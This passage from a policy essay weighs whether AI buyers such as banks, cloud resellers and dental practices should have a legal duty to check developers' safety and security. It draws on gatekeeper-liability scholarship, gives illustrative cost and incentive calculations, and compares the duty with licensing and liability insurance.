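Customers acting together might have more effect. If 10,000 of them would leave unless the developer improved its security, the chance of averting the theft might rise to, say, 0.5%. The expected gain would be 0.1 × 0.005 × $10 billion = $5 million, but 10,000 checks at $20,000 each would cost $200 million. As a way to prevent catastrophe, a duty on all buyers makes sense only if it leads many of them to act together and each check costs very little.

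### Large buyers could act as gatekeepers

Lawyers have long debated when to make one party responsible for stopping another's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered liability for people who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four tests for when such liability is appropriate:

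1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
2. The would-be gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
3. They can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could turn.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Governments, the largest banks and the cloud providers that resell models pass some of these tests.

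A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns, so the threat of damages or fines can't fully deter carelessness. But the United States has hardly tried direct penalties, since no general federal law yet sets safety requirements for developers. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show. It will be especially hard for lawmakers who haven't yet regulated developers directly.

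Large buyers clearly lack sufficient reasons of their own, because they would bear little of the loss from a catastrophe.

It is doubtful that buyers could reliably prevent unsafe practices. A developer would notice if Amazon or the US government stopped buying, but it could still sell directly to other customers. A cloud provider has more power over a developer that trains models on its machines, because it can cut off access to them. Large buyers may also be unwilling to act. Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they resell, and the Pentagon used its buying power to press for fewer restrictions.

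Cost is the smallest obstacle for a large buyer like Microsoft. Microsoft could easily afford a $20,000 check, and it could hire specialists to read an audit report and pass the result to thousands of customers. But it has no American safety standard to check developers against.

### Small buyers can do little more than look up a name

A dental practice and a large bank both have little reason of their own to ask about catastrophic risk, but the practice is far less able to prevent a catastrophe. No developer would change its security to keep a single dentist. The practice also couldn't interpret the results of a test for dangerous capabilities, and paying someone to do so might cost more than the software.

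Zittrain describes Kraakman's three roles for gatekeepers. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to the authorities. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds. A chaperone has a close, continuing relationship with a client and can supervise its behaviour. A cloud provider might be able to chaperone a developer. A dentist who buys access to an AI model could act as a bouncer if someone else supplied the list of developers to turn away.

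Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. If the law made dentists liable for what the developers of their software do, many would stop using the software, and their patients would lose whatever benefit it brought.

The form of liability matters for large buyers too. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a later review of employers' liability for their staff and other agents, warns that holding companies liable for people they can't monitor is unlikely to reduce accidents. Kraakman adds that a company may prefer not to investigate if whatever it finds can later count against it in court. A bank that read an audit report, noticed a failed control and carried on would then be in a worse position than one that never asked for the report. One remedy Kraakman discusses is to make companies liable for failing to take reasonable steps to monitor. A bank would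 then be penalised for not checking its AI developer, rather than for everything the developer did.

### What a duty could achieve

The main argument for a duty is that buyers have leverage when they act together. *The New Gatekeepers*, by the law professor Rory Van Loo, describes how American regulators already use this leverage by requiring Facebook to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, Citibank to audit call centres for deceptive sales, and Exxon to review the environmental standards of offshore platforms. These companies must write a right to inspect into their contracts and put pressure on businesses that break the rules. This helps regulators with limited resources, because the companies already deal with the businesses the regulators want to reach.

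Buyers may have less leverage over an AI developer than Exxon has over its contractors. Those contractors depend on a handful of oil companies, whereas a developer may have millions of individual subscribers, whom a duty on organisations wouldn't cover. Buyers would also have to ask for the same thing, because if one wanted stricter safeguards and another wanted fewer, the developer could sell them different versions.

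A duty could also reward careful developers. A developer that spends $50 million on better security may now gain no customers from it, because customers can't see the difference or don't care. If buyers could use only developers that met a standard, the spending would let the developer sell to them. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, by the law professor Stephen Choi, argues that the market often gives certifiers enough reason to screen products accurately without being legally required to. This argument is more convincing when buyers want the quality for themselves. A bank that needs a certificate only to satisfy the law would accept the cheapest one, so somebody would have to supervise the certifiers.

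Another attraction of a duty on buyers is that it can reach developers abroad. Belgium can't easily send inspectors to a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but it can control what Belgian hospitals buy. If enough countries imposed the duty, a developer would have to meet the standard wherever it was based.

The EU's AI Act already does part of what a duty on buyers would do, because it applies directly to foreign developers that offer models in Europe. A duty on buyers can't stop a foreign developer from training a dangerous model for its home market, or criminals from downloading published weights. Governments might also use such a rule to protect domestic companies, as observers suspected China of doing when it discouraged the use of unregistered foreign models.

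### Duplicated work and false comfort

The most obvious objection is waste. Suppose 10,000 organisations buy from the same developer. The figures below are invented, but they are roughly in line with the estimated cost of a moderately deep audit.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every buyer does a full check | 10,000 × $20,000 | $200 million |
| One audit, and every buyer looks up the result | $2 million + 10,000 × $20 | $2.2 million |
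| One audit, which 50 large buyers examine in full while the rest look up the result | $2 million + 50 × $20,000 + 9,950 × $20 | $3.2 million |

Only the arrangements with a shared audit cost less than the expected gain of $5 million. A shared audit would also save the developer time. If each full check took the developer's staff ten hours, 10,000 checks would take 100,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for 50 people.

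Some repetition is useful, because a second examiner may notice what the first missed, as Nestlé's auditors may have done at the peanut plants. But the fiftieth bank to read the same report is unlikely to find anything the other 49 overlooked. Guarding against a careless auditor justifies the extra $1 million in the last row but not the extra $198 million in the first.

A certificate can also give false comfort. A buyer that has one may stop asking questions, and a court or regulator may treat the buyer leniently for relying on an expert. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that companies should get credit for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be transparent about their work. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't clearly meet this condition, since it would shield verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes and let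 developers redact the reports.

The risk that certificates give buyers false comfort is a reason to be careful about how much legal protection they provide, but a weak reason to do without them. Buyers who have no certificate to rely on usually buy anyway, without investigating the developer themselves. Lawmakers could say that a valid certificate shows the buyer did its duty to check, but does not excuse it for ignoring a later warning.

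### A duty could favour large developers

A $1 million audit is 0.1% of a developer's budget if that budget is $1 billion, but 10% if it is $10 million. If every customer demanded an audit, small developers might have to leave the market, and buyers would depend even more on the few developers that remained. Those few would then have less reason to improve their terms or disclose more to customers.

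Exempting small developers would solve much of this, if buyers knew about the exemption. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A public register could list smaller developers as "exempt", so cautious lawyers didn't mistake a missing certificate for a failed audit. The exemption would carry some risk, because a small company can modify a powerful open model and remove its safeguards. A threshold based on what the model can do would catch such a company, but would be harder to apply than one based on spending.

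### Making others responsible could let developers relax

A duty on buyers might also encourage developers to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of a developer and an integrator. The developer first chooses how safe to make its AI model. The integrator then improves the product further, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

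The effect is easy to see with a simple version and invented numbers. Let d be the units of safety that the developer adds and s the total in the finished product. Customers pay for safety, so each company earns $2 million for every unit in s. Adding safety becomes more expensive the more a company adds, so that their profits, in millions of dollars, are

developer: 2s − d²

integrator: 2s − (s − d)²

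| Rule | Developer adds | Integrator adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Integrator's product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $0.36 million |
| Developer must add 1.2 and the product must reach 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | $3.56 million | $3.31 million |

Without a rule, each company adds one unit of safety, because a further unit would cost it more than it earned. When a rule requires the integrator to bring the total to 1.8, the developer adds nothing, because it knows the integrator will make up the difference. The integrator adds more than before, but the product is less safe than with no rule. When both companies have to contribute, the product is safer and both earn more, because each can count on the other to do its part.

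Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in a wide range of settings. The harmful rule is a weak one. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by one of the researchers in Fast Company Middle East, defines a weak rule as a minimum no higher than the companies would have reached anyway. The article compares such a rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duty on their suppliers, who could then relax their own quality controls. It also says that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether audits, taxes or liability would work best.

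Real integrators are less able than the one in the model to make up for a developer's neglect. They can add a filter to their own product, but they can't guard the developer's copy of the weights. It would therefore be a poor rule that told integrators and hospitals only to "ensure that the AI is safe". A duty to buy only from developers that meet a published standard, by contrast, sets a minimum for the developer's own work. This duty is closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one, as long as someone verifies that developers meet the standard.

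### Licensing or insuring developers instead

Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by regulating developers directly. Under a licensing system, a developer would need approval before training or releasing a model above some threshold. The regulator could examine models that only the developer's staff use, and it could act on behalf of people who buy nothing. Its decision would also cover individual subscribers and people who download published weights.

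The usual objection to government licensing is that officials understand the most advanced systems less well than the laboratories do. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes this as the reasoning of those who prefer licensed private verifiers. The worry is fair, but it counts even more strongly against relying on buyers, who generally know less than a specialised regulator would. A weakness more particular to licensing is that one office could block a model for political reasons, or approve a dangerous one for everybody. Developers abroad could also ignore the licence unless buyers at home had to check for it.

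The same article favours compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that accepts a careless developer may have to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor that passes one keeps its fee. The insurer therefore has reason to inspect thoroughly and to charge careless developers more. Italy has taken a step towards making such insurance useful to victims. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system can claim directly from the responsible company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

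The effect of insurance on a developer's behaviour would depend on the policy's limit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe, and a careless one a 1 in 200 chance. An insurer that covered the whole loss would pay out an average of $50 million a year for the careful developer and $250 million for the careless one, so being careful could save a developer around $200 million a year in premiums. If the policy paid at most $1 billion, the averages would be $1 million and $5 million, and the saving only around $4 million. No insurer is likely to cover one client for $50 billion. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate the chances from, so they would have to rely on much the same tests and audits as everyone else.

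Insurance also depends on liability. If people harmed by a stolen model couldn't successfully sue the developer, its insurer would have no claims to pay and no reason to inspect the developer's security.

### A look-up for most buyers and a fuller duty for the largest

A duty only to consult a public register would suit small buyers, because a clerk could do it in minutes without any expertise. It would also close the gap that national borders leave in a licensing system, by preventing domestic organisations from buying unlicensed foreign models. But the duty would help prevent catastrophe only to the extent that the register does. If the register only repeated the names and addresses that developers had filed, 10,000 look-ups would cost $200,000 and achieve almost nothing.

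Governments, cloud resellers and other large buyers could do more by reading the full audit report, questioning the developer about any exceptions in it, requiring notice of weakened safeguards and telling the regulator what they found. Cloud resellers are the best place to begin, because one reseller's refusal to offer a model affects thousands of customers and because the seller hasn't evaluated most of the models in a catalogue like Microsoft's. The duty could apply only to models from the largest developers, or to models above a set level of capability, rather than to all 1,900 in Microsoft's catalogue.

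A duty on buyers would give a few companies considerable power. Van Loo warns that badly designed duties of this kind give companies broad, unaccountable authority. Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own models, so either could use a safety check as an excuse to drop a rival. A reseller should therefore apply a public standard rather than its own, give written reasons for refusing a developer, and let the developer appeal to the regulator. Government buyers would need the same constraints.

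When several large buyers check the same developer, each may also assume that another has done the most difficult checks. Tuch describes how banks, lawyers and accountants working on the same deal can leave similar gaps. He examines a proposal that would make such gatekeepers report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator in return for protection from lawsuits. The regulator could then combine what each had noticed. Under such a rule, a bank that stopped buying from a developer because of something in a confidential report could take its concerns to the regulator.

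The protection is hard to get right. If it is narrow, reporting a suspicion can leave the bank worse off, because the report proves that the bank knew of a warning sign. If it is broad, the bank can file a vague report and stop looking. For AI buyers, a sensible middle course would be to protect the buyer from liability for reporting, but still require it to finish its check and act on the result.
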